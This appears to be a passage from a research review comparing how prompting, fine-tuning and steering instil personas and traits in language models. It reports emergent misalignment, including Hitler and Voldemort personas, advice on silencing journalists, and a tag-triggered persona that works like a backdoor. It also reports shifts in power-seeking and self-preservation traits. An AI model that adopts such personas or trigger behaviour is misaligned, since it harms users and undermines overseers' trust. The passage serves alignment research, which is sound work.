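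With about six facts in its prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time. This rate rose with the number of facts along an S-shaped curve, which the belief-updating formula fitted well. As the model switched persona, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell from about 91 to 74.

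Berczi and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts and tried to reverse the effect with contrary examples in the prompt. In these examples, the assistant says, for instance, that it is an AI and doesn't wear glasses. The contrary examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two epochs of training, but only 14% after five.

The additive formula predicts this pattern. Without contrary examples, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two epochs (log odds of 0.9) and 99% after five (log odds of 4.6). Suppose the contrary examples lower the log odds by 3 in both cases. The rate then falls to 11% after two epochs, a relative drop of 85%, but only to 83% after five, a relative drop of 16%. The same examples lower the rate much less after five epochs, even though the calculation assumes that the extra training did not make the model less responsive to prompts. This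 is only a rough check, because the calculation uses identity rates while the reported recovery was in alignment. Many other accounts would also predict that stronger training is harder to reverse.

Other results fit the formula less well. After one or two epochs of training, the first four to eight contrary examples made the model more likely to identify as Hitler. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format initially evoked the persona because it resembled the training data. They also trained a model to adopt the persona only when a special tag appeared. Contrary examples with the tag reduced how often it identified as Hitler from 60% to 0%, but those without the tag raised the rate to 72%. A single running total of evidence cannot explain this, so they suggest that the model keeps separate beliefs for tagged and untagged text.

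Three datasets, consisting of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, cause weird generalisation in training but had essentially no effect in the prompt, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompting needs a coherent persona that was common in the original training data. That may explain why the prompts failed, but not why training on the same data causes weird generalisation. The formula can fit the difference by assigning a large effect to training and almost none to the prompt, but then it no longer predicts one effect from the other.

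Berczi and colleagues conclude that training and prompting seem to act on the same underlying belief state, but their evidence is entirely behavioural. They propose, as future work, searching for a "Hitler direction" in the activations and testing whether training shifts it. Two separate internal changes could both produce S-shaped curves, so the curves alone do not show that P and F point in the same direction.

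A reader found that Llama commented on the apparent profile instead of adopting it. Berczi and colleagues replied that personas from in-context examples are "largely role-play", and that the models often recognise that the user wants them to play someone and work out whom. Early experiments suggested to them that fine-tuned personas are less like an act. The truth-probe results of Sturgeon and colleagues agree with this only in part, since persona SFT barely changed those results either.

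In a follow-up study of nine personas and thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that 3 to 10 facts were enough for models to adopt a persona half the time. Harmless personas caused almost no misalignment, but models that adopted harmful ones expressed those personas' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time.

How a model behaves in a role also depends on the method used to give it that role. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways of making GPT-4.1 play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. All four versions gave his name when asked who they were. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while those with a system prompt or fine-tuning gave advice. A two-sentence system prompt matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, although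 fine-tuning caused more misalignment on a few measures. Matching the four versions by their answers to "Who are you?" would therefore leave large differences in their behaviour.

### Prompts that match the direction but not the size

Harmful or false examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 16 examples of bad medical, financial or sports advice and asked them questions on other subjects. Some Qwen models never gave misaligned answers, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them 21% of the time. With common misconceptions as the examples, such as the idea that red makes bulls angry, Gemini's rate was 24%. Two examples were enough for some effect.

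A prompt's strength depends on its instructions as well as its number of examples. In Afonin and colleagues' experiments, the 24% rate fell to 1% when they told Gemini to prioritise safety and rose to 41% when they told it to prioritise following the context. A curve over the number of examples therefore applies only to the instructions used to measure it.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) directly compares prompting with fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers to economics questions, with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant. The models' answers moved in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday preferences. The researchers also put five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt, repeating this with five different samples.

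On new economics questions, the five examples produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects, they usually produced a shift in the same direction as training, but a much smaller one, especially with the right-wing examples. Graham and colleagues call this gap generalisation amplification. The prompts also did not produce the most extreme answers, such as endorsements of political violence.

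Training went through 200 examples four times, which is 160 times as many examples as the prompt contained. The similar scores on economics make the comparison fairer, because they roughly match the two methods on the intended behaviour. But if those scores were close to their maximum, the training could still have been much stronger. Repeating the test with all 200 examples in the prompt, or with an earlier training checkpoint, would show how much of the gap comes from the mismatch.

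The gap also varies between datasets. Graham and colleagues applied their method to another group's data for training a model to claim to be conscious. Examples in the prompt changed the model's stated preferences almost as much as training did (average scores of 27.4% and 31.5%), while a prompt that described the persona reached 82.3%. With insecure code, however, examples did not cause the broad misalignment that training causes. Graham and colleagues also report that examples matched their fine-tuned models more closely than other kinds of prompt did. Examples are useful for previewing the effects of fine-tuning, but training may still be unsafe even if the examples have little or no effect.

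### Comparing side effects

Matching the intended behaviour makes it possible to compare what else each method changes. Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, gave two small models the five main personality traits through examples in the prompt and through LoRA training. In Gemma-2-2B, they also used steering. They did not match the methods' strength, but some of the results happen to be close. These are the changes for Llama-3-8B, where a higher bias score means more stereotyped answers:

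| Trait | Trait score, examples | Trait score, LoRA | Bias score, examples | Bias score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.94 | +0.90 | +3.8 | +4.7 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.83 | +0.84 | +10.3 | +8.3 |
| Neuroticism | +0.99 | +1.00 | −0.9 | +8.8 |
| Agreeableness | +0.32 | +0.95 | −2.4 | +16.4 |
| Openness | +0.17 | +0.06 | +13.1 | +6.3 |

For extraversion and conscientiousness, the two methods produced similar amounts of the trait and similar changes in bias. For neuroticism, the trait scores matched but the bias scores did not. The difference for agreeableness is harder to interpret, because LoRA produced three times as much of the trait. The original model's scores also differed between the two sets of runs, and the prompts contained examples of all five traits, so small differences may mean little.

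In Gemma, steering raised trait scores the least, by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.69 for examples and 0.74 for LoRA. It also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 26 percentage points, compared with 7 for each of the other two methods.

Testing steering at a single strength can be misleading, since weaker steering might have had smaller side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) therefore plots the intended effect against side effects at a range of strengths, with prompting, LoRA and SFT as baselines. Both kinds of effect generally grew as steering became stronger. In the two models tested, no steering method had a larger intended effect than prompting without also having larger side effects overall.

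The October 2026 study *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* compares prompting and training on a common scale. The researchers tried to raise 24 traits with a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, SFT on 50 examples, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that had a high trait score. They then measured how much each attempt changed all 24 traits.

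A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the scores to log odds. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 99 counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 90, so a method does not look weak just because a trait was already near its maximum. They averaged the results over questions and divided by the trait's typical spread. They excluded 24 of 240 runs that barely changed the intended trait, including six of the 24 runs with examples in Qwen3.5-9B.

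In the remaining runs, together with 21 that lowered a trait, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the intended one (median ratio 0.27). The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and type of model. Stronger runs tended to have larger side effects (rank correlation 0.45), so a method that seems to have few side effects may simply be weak. The ratio partly corrects for this, but some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are so closely related that a change in one alongside the other is hardly a side effect.

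Prompting and training had side effects of similar relative size, but not always on the same traits. The side effects of system prompts and SFT had a rank correlation of 0.58. Predicting each side effect of SFT from its average across other trained traits also gives 0.58, so much of the agreement may come from changes that occur regardless of the trait. Prompting with examples had a correlation with SFT of 0.67 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.16 in the chat version. SFT's side effects in other models were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.71, which suggests that the method itself affects which other traits change.

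Two shifts with a high cosine may still have different side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that the similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in how much steering one behaviour changed another. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour it affected. Researchers who want to know whether a prompt and a training run have the same side effects therefore need to measure those effects directly, at several matched strengths.
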